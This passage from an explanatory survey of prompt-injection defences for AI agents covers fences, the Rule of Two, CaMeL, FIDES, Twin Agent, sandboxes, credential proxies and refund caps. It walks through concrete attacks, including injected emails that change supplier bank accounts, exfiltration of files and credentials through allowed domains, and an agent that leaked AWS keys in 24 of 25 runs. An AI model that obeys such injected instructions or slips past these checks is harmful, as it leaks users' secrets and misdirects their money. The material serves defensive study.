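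### A proof about when to cut off outward action

An agent cannot abuse a power it does not have, but this leaves open exactly when the power has to be removed. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, answers this question for a simplified kind of agent. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results.

The first difficulty is defining a leak. A definition that forbids all disclosure would reject useful agents, such as an assistant whose job is to answer every emailed meeting request with its owner's availability, even though this gives private data to strangers. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted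 content.

To test for a leak, take two runs in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets differ. Call the secrets σ₁ and σ₂. If the attacker observes different behaviour in the two runs, the agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂). The agent is *relatively secure* if:

every pair (σ₁, σ₂) that the agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

The reference agent may receive a different email from the one the real agent receives, so the definition allows intended disclosures. If an injection saying "send your calendar" obtains the calendar, it reveals only what a genuine meeting request would have obtained. But the agent fails the test if an injection obtains a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

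In another of Dongol's examples, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email while it has her account number in memory. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. The agent is secure if it can only read the inbox or only load web pages, but it leaks the number if it can do both.

A *fence* is a monitor that permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, is that any plan run under a fence is relatively secure, regardless of which text the model mistakes for an instruction. The model has no planted instruction to obey before the first untrusted read, and the monitor silently denies every injected call afterward. The reference agent can wait while those calls fail and then take the same next step as the real agent, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

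Three small examples show why the timing matters. In each, the agent can send messages, reads an untrusted email and reads a secret, and its plan includes a step that disables sending:

| Example | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read the secret, disable sending | An injected call can send the secret before the last step |
| Middle fence | Read the email, disable sending, read the secret | An injected call can send private data already in memory, for example from an earlier session |
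| Early fence | Disable sending, read the email, read the secret | Relatively secure |

Meta's one-way switch follows the same order as the middle fence. The agent browses, loses its connection, and then opens internal systems. This order is safe only if the agent has nothing private when it starts browsing, including in its saved memory and the user's prompt. Lockdown Mode's cached browsing is closer to the early fence, because ChatGPT loses its live connection before it reads the first page.

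An agent that answers one email after another will need its sending tool back. Dongol shows that restoring the tool while the old email is still in the context causes a leak, and proves that the monitor can safely restore it at the start of a fresh session. That session must clear everything retained from untrusted content, so a summary saved to memory would break the guarantee. For endless loops, the proof also requires that the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever.

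The theorem has several limits that matter to companies:

- **It covers only leaks.** An injection that deletes a file or pays a false refund without disclosing anything is outside its scope.
- **The plan comes first.** A trusted planner has to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to give a reference agent. The support agent is therefore excluded.
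- **Each injection is a single call.** An injected program can defeat a fence by changing data that the plan later sends. The model must also obey on a schedule fixed in advance, so it cannot decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's replies.
- **The attacker sees only some things.** The guarantee covers the content and order of messages, but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages does not count as a leak by itself.
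- **It does not measure how much leaks.** Suppose an agent tells strangers whether they have guessed a PIN correctly. An injection that reveals the whole PIN would pass the test, because for any two PINs some guess would already distinguish them.

The company also has to meet the proof's assumptions. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content must go through the monitor, and attackers must not be able to see which calls the monitor refuses. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not count as a trusted source. Usefulness has to be tested separately, because a monitor that denies everything is relatively secure.

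The warnings are more useful than the guarantee for an agent that chooses its own calls. The late fence fails even when a trusted planner has fixed every step, and an agent with more freedom could fail in the same way. But the theorem does not prove that an early fence makes such an agent safe.

### Harm that needs no private data

Willison initially praised the Rule of Two without reservation. He later updated his November 2025 post to object to Meta's diagram, which labelled the overlap between untrusted input and changing state as "safe". He argued that an agent with both powers can do harm without access to private data, and that adding an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

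Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox isolated from production. Meta also changed the label on every two-power overlap from "safe" to "lower risk".

Under Ayzenberg's clarification, a team should label every tool that changes something important as both [B] and [C]. This includes `issue_refund`, because the payment system is important. An agent with just `read_ticket` and `issue_refund` then holds all three powers and breaks the rule, so the rule covers the refund attack. The support agent's map gives `issue_refund` only an outward-action label, which makes the same agent seem to hold two powers and pass.

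This makes the rule stricter than "choose two" suggests. An agent that reads outsiders' text must not make important changes unsupervised, even if it never sees private data. Willison had already endorsed research in June 2025 that proposed the same principle, that untrusted input should never be able to trigger a consequential action.

An agent in [AB] can also do harm. The CV screener in the company-wide table has no outward tools, but a line hidden in a CV could still lead the recruiter to interview the wrong person. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or misinformation in its answers. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

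### Trusted senders and teams of agents

A [BC] agent is only as safe as the sources it trusts. If Email-Bot accepts mail from close friends, an attacker can reach it by taking over a friend's account. Meta's internal coding agent has the same weakness, because it filters text by author and an attacker could control an approved author's account.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested an attack from a familiar email address on a team of five agents that paid a small firm's suppliers. One agent read email, one checked invoices, one approved payments, one made them, and a coordinator managed the work and kept the bank's list of payees. Each agent on its own obeyed the Rule of Two. Of the three powers, the email agent had only access to untrusted input. The other four could access private data and make changes but could not read the inbox.

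The agents passed text to one another, though. Before running the team, Alhindi traced every route that text could take. By this test, a team breaks the Rule of Two if untrusted text and private data can both reach any agent that can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents failed. Text from an email could reach the invoice agent directly, the coordinator through the invoice agent, and the approval and payment agents through a ledger in which the invoice agent wrote notes.

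The test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if the attacker had taken over the mailbox, and included a genuine invoice. A note in it told any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. A filter that accepted only known suppliers would have let the email through. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the supplier's account 7 times. In one of those runs it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have used the new ones. The attack worked without sending any of the firm's data to the attacker.

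Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program, with no language model, that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discarded the rest. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and Alhindi tried only one malicious email, so 7 in 40 is a poor guide to how often a current system would fail. But the route the note took does not depend on the model, and a team that applies the Rule of Two to each session separately would miss it.

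The extraction program works because paying an invoice requires only a few fixed fields, but an agent summarising a customer's complaint needs the customer's own words. For such cases, Alhindi suggests removing either access to private data or the power to act from every agent the text can reach, or cutting the links that carry the text to those agents.

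## The view that the powers can stay if the parts holding them are separated

Alhindi's repaired payment team kept all three powers but let only a few fixed fields from each email reach the agents that handled money. Some researchers think companies can build many agents this way, dividing the powers between parts that exchange very little.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Its principle, which Willison endorsed, is that untrusted input must never be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must not cause harm later either, for example through a link that leaks data.

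Unlike the Rule of Two, which limits the number of powers in a session, this principle limits what can influence each action. It would let a system read a stranger's email, open private files and send a message in one unsupervised run, as long as nothing in the email could cause the system to send the message. This restriction makes agents less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they recommend agents built for particular applications.

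### Six ways to divide an agent

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss". Outsiders can send the employee calendar invitations, so any entry might contain planted instructions. An ordinary agent reads the calendar before deciding what to do next, so planted instructions could change the recipient or add a search of the employee's mailbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that limit this influence.

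In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. To send the schedule, a developer would write a command in advance that copies the day's calendar entries into an email to the employee's manager. No model reads the calendar, so an instruction planted there can't influence one, although its text still reaches the manager's inbox. The person making the request can still manipulate the choice of action, so every item on the menu has to be safe. The pattern suits a customer-service chatbot that fetches a link to the customer's last order or points to the page for changing a password, but developers have to foresee every request.

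The *plan-then-execute* pattern lets the model choose its tool calls, but only before it reads any outside text, and software then holds the agent to that plan. For example, a plan to send the boss today's schedule would have two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address. A malicious invitation can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email, because the model writes the body after reading the calendar. The pattern suits email and calendar assistants because the right sequence of steps rarely depends on a message's contents. It protects much less when the tools are broad. An agent whose plan allows only searching for and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

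For work on many documents, the *map-reduce* pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no harmful tools. Each model returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, a malicious file could be wrongly included but can't affect how the system treats other files. The pattern also suits the CV screener, since a malicious CV could raise its own score but couldn't lower a rival's. It is less useful for the schedule, because the boss needs to know what the meetings are.

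The more general *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, splits the work between two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$SCHEDULE`, and the privileged model can call a tool to email `$SCHEDULE` to the boss without seeing its contents. An attacker can still control those contents through the outside text. If the quarantined model has also received private data, the attacker can make it hide some in the answer, for example as invisible characters. The pattern suits an assistant that summarises outsiders' emails, or one that compares hotels using the hotels' own descriptions.

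*Code-then-execute* extends the same idea by having the privileged model write a complete program. In the schedule example, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries and emails the result. The attacker can again change the body of the email but not the steps. The pattern suits tasks with many steps whose logic the user's request already determines, such as booking the hotel that best meets a set of criteria.

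*Context-minimization* mainly guards against malicious users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words from the context, and only then writes the reply. The customer can still influence the query, and if the system keeps its own summary of the request, an instruction can survive in that summary. The pattern therefore works best for public chatbots that answer from trusted material, such as the leaflets supplied with medicines. It adds little protection in the schedule task, where the user is trusted. Willison (2025) was slightly confused by this pattern, but thought it should work if the query's result could not contain any of the original prompt.

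Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* revealed a flaw in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose the employee tells the assistant that the boss's address is in the team's meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the schedule there. But a quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an instruction planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the plan unchanged and sends the schedule to the attacker.

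DeepMind's system, CaMeL, is a form of code-then-execute designed to catch this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out each step.
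3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, a quarantined model extracts it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values it derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with that tool's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

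For the schedule, the program might look like this:

```
entries = read_calendar("today")
schedule = quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", entries)
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Find my boss's email address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=schedule)
```

Several people can edit the notes, so the interpreter treats `notes`, and therefore `address`, as untrusted. If the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at the last line and prompts the employee to confirm the address. If the address had come from the company's staff directory, the interpreter would have sent the email without confirmation. It would also require confirmation for a legitimate address from the notes, because the check depends on the address's source and doesn't require detecting an attack.

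Separating the models can also protect privacy. The quarantined model has an easier job than the privileged one, so it could be a small model that the company runs on its own machines. An outside supplier could then provide the privileged model without seeing the contents of the calendar or the notes.

Dongol tested designs of this kind using the fence theorem's definition of relative security. An injection cannot add a tool call to a dual LLM plan, but without tags the plan can still leak data. In one example, an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the plan sends it. Tags prevent this only under certain conditions. If an attacker can see a refused request and the values in it, the refusal can disclose the notes. A company that logs refusals should therefore keep outsiders from reading the logs.

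Using Python made CaMeL easier to build, because models write Python well, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python features such as error handling make it hard to guarantee where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

### FIDES: checking labels before each call

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES relies on information-flow control, an established security technique that labels data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before the data can do harm.

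Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and combining trusted with untrusted data gives an untrusted result. The confidentiality label can be a simple "public" or "secret", or a list of people allowed to read the data. When FIDES combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers of the combined text = readers of item 1 ∩ readers of item 2

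If every tool result went straight into the model's context, one email from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides any result whose label is more restrictive than the context's. It puts the result in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern, and shows the model only the variable's name. Other results stay visible, so the model can use them to choose its next step.

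Before a tool runs, FIDES can apply two policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data has influenced it. A company can relax this policy to let outsiders supply a message's text but not its recipient. The confidentiality policy allows a message only if every recipient is already allowed to read its contents. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same labels to agents that type commands, notes that a company can also require a call to satisfy only one of the two policies. Data can then reach someone who wasn't already allowed to read it, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it.

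Microsoft has published an example policy of this kind for posting messages in its Teams software. The policy allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the contents. Otherwise, the system must ask the user. Suppose Ana asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss, John. The calendar has two entries. Ana created one and shared it with John, so it is trusted and both of them may read it. The other is an invitation from Lee, a supplier, so it is untrusted and only Ana and Lee may read it. A schedule containing both entries is untrusted, and only Ana may read all of it, so the system must ask her before sending it to John.

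| What the agent does | Context | Readers of the schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the schedule in a variable and sends it to John | Trusted | Ana | Sends it |
| Reads both entries, then tries to send the schedule to John | Untrusted | Ana | Asks Ana |
| Reads both entries, obeys an instruction in Lee's invitation and tries to send the schedule to Lee | Untrusted | Ana | Asks Ana |
| Reads both entries, but Lee had also invited John | Untrusted | Ana, John | Sends it to John |

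In the top row, John may not be entitled to read Lee's invitation, but Ana chose where to send the schedule, and no outsider influenced her choice. In the bottom row, Lee's text may have influenced the message, but John could already read everything in the calendar entries. A company that enforced both policies in full would block all four messages, including the two harmless ones.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose its next step. An employee might ask it to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether one does, then reveal only that answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, another quarantined query puts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.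 The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but a policy can make an exception for it because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues prove that the checks can stop an agent from directly passing secret data to an unauthorised place. The proof does not cover what an outsider could infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls. They judged that also blocking inference from the order of calls would make agents too restricted to use.

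### Twin Agent: passing only short hints

A coding agent often needs more than a yes or no. It may need to know which function is failing and what the user was doing at the time. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and can send a short message in ordinary language to a Safe Agent. Only the Safe Agent can take privileged actions, such as changing files, and it cannot read the untrusted text.

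At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Because both agents share that history, the hint needs to contain only information missing from it. In the coding tests, software limited hints to 100 characters, and a separate detector blocked any hint that looked like an injection. The Safe Agent also had a standing instruction to treat hints as background information, never as commands.

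Twin Agent requires fewer changes to an existing agent than CaMeL does, but its security depends on the assumption that attackers will struggle to write a short hint that gets past the detector and also misleads the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues expect this because they observed that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to be long. They acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, and an attack designed around its defences succeeded in 11 of 232 coding tasks.

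The result also depends on which text the team treats as untrusted. In the coding tests, that was only the bug report. The Safe Agent could read the whole code repository and the output of every command it ran, so instructions planted in a third-party package's documentation could have reached it without passing through a hint. A company would need to send that material through the Explore Agent too.

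### Attackers can still corrupt a permitted message

All these designs protect the choice of action better than they protect its content. In the schedule task, a planted invitation could remove a meeting or add a request for the boss to approve a payment. The request would come from the employee's own address, so the boss would be more likely to believe it. If the boss also has an agent, that agent might read the email and obey it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies injections that pass from one agent to another.

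Developers can limit content to forms that leave little room for an attack, such as numbers or a choice from a list. This works for an invoice total but not for a summary, which needs words. Even short text can be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely learn about outside software from a strictly formatted description with names of at most 30 characters. Willison replied with `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, a 29-character name that refers to a command for deleting files.

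Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that attackers sometimes gain little from the attacks that remain possible. A CV that tricks an isolated model into giving it a high score achieves no more than a convincing but false CV would. This is a good answer for tasks in which outsiders are supposed to make a case for themselves and someone checks the facts later, but a poor one for the refund attack on the support agent, which consists entirely of a false claim that the goods were damaged. That claim is short enough to fit in one of Twin Agent's hints, and a quarantined model could pass it on by answering yes when asked about damage. Separating the parts cannot establish whether the claim is true, so the shop needs another check before it pays.

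### Someone has to write the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests can wear people down. Willison worries about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies, and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

In a company, the security team could write the policies once for everyone, but the work grows with the number of tools. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, developers have to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. They can take some labels from information the company already has, such as using an email's sender and recipients as its list of allowed readers. If someone has since forwarded the email, that list may be too short, but this leads to an unnecessary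 question rather than a leak.

Forgetting a label can be more dangerous. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that its version of FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the shop's developers forgot to label `fetch_url`, a malicious web page would enter the context as trusted text and the integrity check would let its instructions through. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted. A company can already choose to treat data from unlabelled tools as untrusted, though this will block more calls until every tool is labelled.

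### Some tasks resist advance planning

A coding agent runs a test, reads the error and decides what to try next, so it can't write a full plan at the start. Hu and colleagues make this objection to CaMeL and other designs that plan first. FIDES and Twin Agent allow more feedback, but each piece of information that crosses the boundary gives an attacker more opportunity.

Tools that can run any command make the problem worse, because an attacker can do a lot of damage without leaving the plan. *INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's main principle to agents that type commands and found no measurable gain in security. The test used a simplified check on commands, not the full system, so it mainly shows that a company can't count on CaMeL's protection if it copies only part of the design.

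In other tasks, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. An employee might ask it to read a bill and pay it as the bill directs. Under FIDES, reading the bill makes the context untrusted, so the integrity policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider such failures intended. The company can have a person approve the payment, or extract the amount and payee as fixed fields and check them against its records, but it can't let the agent follow any instruction in the document and also protect it from malicious ones.

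With the support agent, however, the request itself comes from an outsider, so CaMeL's privileged model would read the attacker's words from the start. The shop could write the plan instead. A quarantined model would read the ticket and return an order number and one of a few categories, such as "late delivery" or "damaged goods". Ordinary code would confirm that the order belongs to the customer and then follow the shop's procedure for that category. This would handle common requests safely, and staff could take the rest. The model would have far less freedom than the original agent, a trade-off that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would consider fair.

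### Use in products in 2026

No company appears to have announced a product that runs CaMeL in full, and Twin Agent remains a research design. FIDES is closer to general use, since Microsoft released it in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Developers on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a command window, have also added label checks behind an experimental setting. These checks cover only some of GitHub's tools and no other company's servers.

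Google's Chrome browser uses part of this idea, drawing on the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a malicious page cannot insert instructions into its input directly. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's automatic browsing feature. However, the model that plans the actions still reads untrusted pages, so an attacker can manipulate the plan. The defence therefore depends partly on how well the critic identifies harmful actions.

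Of the available products, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as part of a project's automated jobs, has the clearest separation. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the project but cannot change it directly or see the job's passwords and keys. The agent places its proposed changes in a buffer. After it finishes, other software discards any type of change that the project's owner has not allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.

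GitHub also lets owners restrict what the agent reads, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. An agent that reviews code can be limited to material merged into the project, while one that sorts bug reports has to accept text from outsiders. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system tracks private data but does not yet block it from reaching unauthorised places, so the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

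In July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack of this kind, which it named GitLost. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes how a public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post a public comment. The workflow was allowed to post comments, so holding the comment in a buffer would not have helped unless the checks recognised its contents as private. Aident, which sells software for automating work with agents, recommends limiting each workflow to the current repository, which would leave the agent with no other repository's data to leak.

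## The view that manipulation will succeed and its damage must be capped

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that a company should assume someone will eventually deceive its agent, and should decide beforehand how much that person can gain. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* made a similar case in May. For example, a GitHub workflow that can reach one repository is as easy to manipulate as one that can reach twenty, but an attacker gains less from it. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in an approach that lets customers keep giving agents more work.

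### A support worker who will sometimes be deceived

OpenAI compares an agent to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker has rules to follow but deals all day with customers who may make threats or lie, for example by claiming a refund never arrived. Employers expect some of these attempts to succeed, so they use software that limits how much a worker can refund and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would need in the agent's position, then building those.

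A convincing injection reads like an ordinary request, so OpenAI considers detecting one as hard as detecting a lie, often with too little context to check it. A refund limit caps the loss even when nobody detects the lie. If a shop's payment system refuses any refund above $100, a customer who invents a broken television gets at most $100 from that refund.

Comparing agents with human staff understates one risk. A story that fools one employee may not fool the next, but a company's agents usually all run the same model, so a message that works once will probably work again. A company that limits each refund therefore also needs to limit the total.

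Anthropic separates the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. In the simplest case:

expected loss = chance of failure × damage if it happens

Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while agents' growing access has increased the damage a failure could do. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Suppose a better model cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, and a shop responds by raising its agent's refund limit from $100 to $10,000. The expected loss from each attempt rises from $5 to $50.

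Anthropic puts most of its effort into hard limits on the agent's environment, partly because users approved about 93% of the permission requests it showed them. These limits also apply whether a failure comes from an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal.

Government agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends many of the same limits. But it also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that opens customers' payment records would probably fail that test, however well the company had limited its powers.

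### Limits on files, code and connections

The general principle is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle applies to the files an agent can open, the changes it can make, the places it can connect to and the credentials it can use.

Read-only access stops an attacker from using the agent to delete or alter anything. Anthropic considers an agent that can only read a database suitable for far more situations than one that can write to a live system. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has an intermediate setting that lets the agent read and edit the files in a folder but not delete them.

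File boundaries limit which files the agent can reach. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. From inside, the code can reach only the folder the user selected and a settings folder. A link inside the permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking whether the file is permitted.

A virtual machine is a strong form of sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach. If an attacker gets an agent to run a destructive command, the sandbox confines the damage. Anthropic chooses a sandbox's strength based on how well the user can judge the agent's actions. Claude Code, its coding agent, has a lighter sandbox because most users are programmers who can read a command before approving it. Inside that sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its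 workspace, but it has no network access by default.

A sandbox or permission prompt protects only against what happens after it starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project to review it, and the project's settings file contained a command that ran as Claude Code started, before it asked whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

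Outbound limits allow network connections only to approved destinations, so a manipulated agent cannot send data straight to an attacker's server.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that can read its own credentials can leak them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes an early design for its service that runs agents for other companies. In that design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens, so an injection only had to get Claude to read them. With those tokens, an attacker could have started new sessions without the original restrictions.

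In the current design, the code cannot reach the tokens. A call to an outside tool works as follows:

1. Claude sends the request to a proxy, a program that passes calls on, together with a token that identifies the session.
2. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the real credential from a separate vault.
3. The proxy makes the call to the outside service.

For code repositories, the setup software uses the credential to copy the project and configure the connection, so the agent can upload its changes without handling the credential. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version by the cloud company Vercel in which a firewall adds the credential at the edge of the network.

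This stops an attacker from stealing a credential and using it elsewhere, but the agent can still use the credential through the proxy. If the shop's proxy opens any customer's record on request, an attacker who controls the support agent can open any record too, so the company also has to limit what the credential allows. Anthropic warns against relying on narrow permissions alone, because the company has to guess what a model cannot do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve.

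If a token expires quickly, a thief can use it only briefly. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token that has reduced permissions, is limited to a single session, and can be revoked without affecting the user's own. According to CyberScoop, the six government agencies recommend short-lived credentials and a separate, verified identity for each agent.

Short-lived tokens help less if other software still relies on stored approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent whose permissions the company checks only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its stored approvals to call sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would block the calls to account functions, and separating the agents from each other would keep the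 attacker from reaching billing and refunds.

### Caps on amounts

A refund limit written into an agent's instructions is weak, because an attacker who can manipulate the model into paying a refund may also manipulate it into ignoring the limit. The limit should be in ordinary code that the model cannot change. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and refuses every call unless a rule allows it.

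AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example policy in which only a user named John may issue refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The rule actually checks whether the amount is below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. This mistake does little harm, but it shows why a team should test a cap at its boundary.

A cap on each refund leaves the total open, since an attacker could ask for ten refunds of $499. The rules in AWS's *Temporal policies* can take earlier calls into account, for example to keep a running total or to require an approval within the previous hour. A running total can still fail if it counts the wrong thing. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example with a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any of them has gone through:

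| Transfer | Total completed | Rule that counts completed transfers | Total requested | Rule that counts requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allows it | $2,000 | Allows it |
| Second | $0 | Allows it | $4,000 | Allows it |
| Third | $0 | Allows it | $6,000 | Refuses it |

The rule that counts completed transfers lets $6,000 through. Agents often make several calls at once, so this could happen without any attacker. According to InfoQ, AWS's tools for mathematically analysing simpler rules do not work on rules that depend on earlier calls.

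AWS warns that limits of this kind apply within one session, and a new session resets the count. If the support agent opened a new session for each ticket, an attacker who filed 20 tickets could collect 20 times the cap. The payment system, which every session shares, therefore also needs to limit how much the shop refunds to each customer and in total each day.

### The February 2026 exercise

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by sending an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague ("can you run this for me?"), with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step asked Claude to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent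 the credentials 24 times.

One prompt cannot establish a general success rate, but it shows why the model's defences gave so little protection. They check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Designs that trust the user's request, such as CaMeL, would have had similar trouble because they would have treated the attacker's prompt as the employee's own. They would have needed a separate rule limiting where credentials may be sent.

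Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment hold in such a case. A file boundary would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, and an outbound network limit would have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it. The lighter Claude Code sandbox allows file reads, so protection there would have depended on the network limit.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. When staff posted it in Anthropic's Slack for discussion, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

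### An allowed domain is a grant of everything it offers

Cowork limited outbound network traffic from the start, but attackers could still get files out. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after the product's release. A user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and uploaded a file with instructions hidden in tiny white text. The instructions told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's own file service, using the attacker's access key. The network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic because Cowork needs it to work. The file arrived in the attacker's account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

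PromptArmor used one of Anthropic's smaller models for this demonstration, but in a separate test it also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. It reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there. When Anthropic allowed its own domain, it also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account. The same problem would arise if a company let an agent connect to a file-sharing service where both the company and the attacker have accounts.

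To fix Cowork, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers could not have done this check because they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software.

The virtual machine worked as intended, but the network filter, which Anthropic had written itself, failed. Anthropic advises companies to use established isolation software where they can, since attackers have tested it for years, and to examine their own additions most closely.

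### Permissions that change with the task

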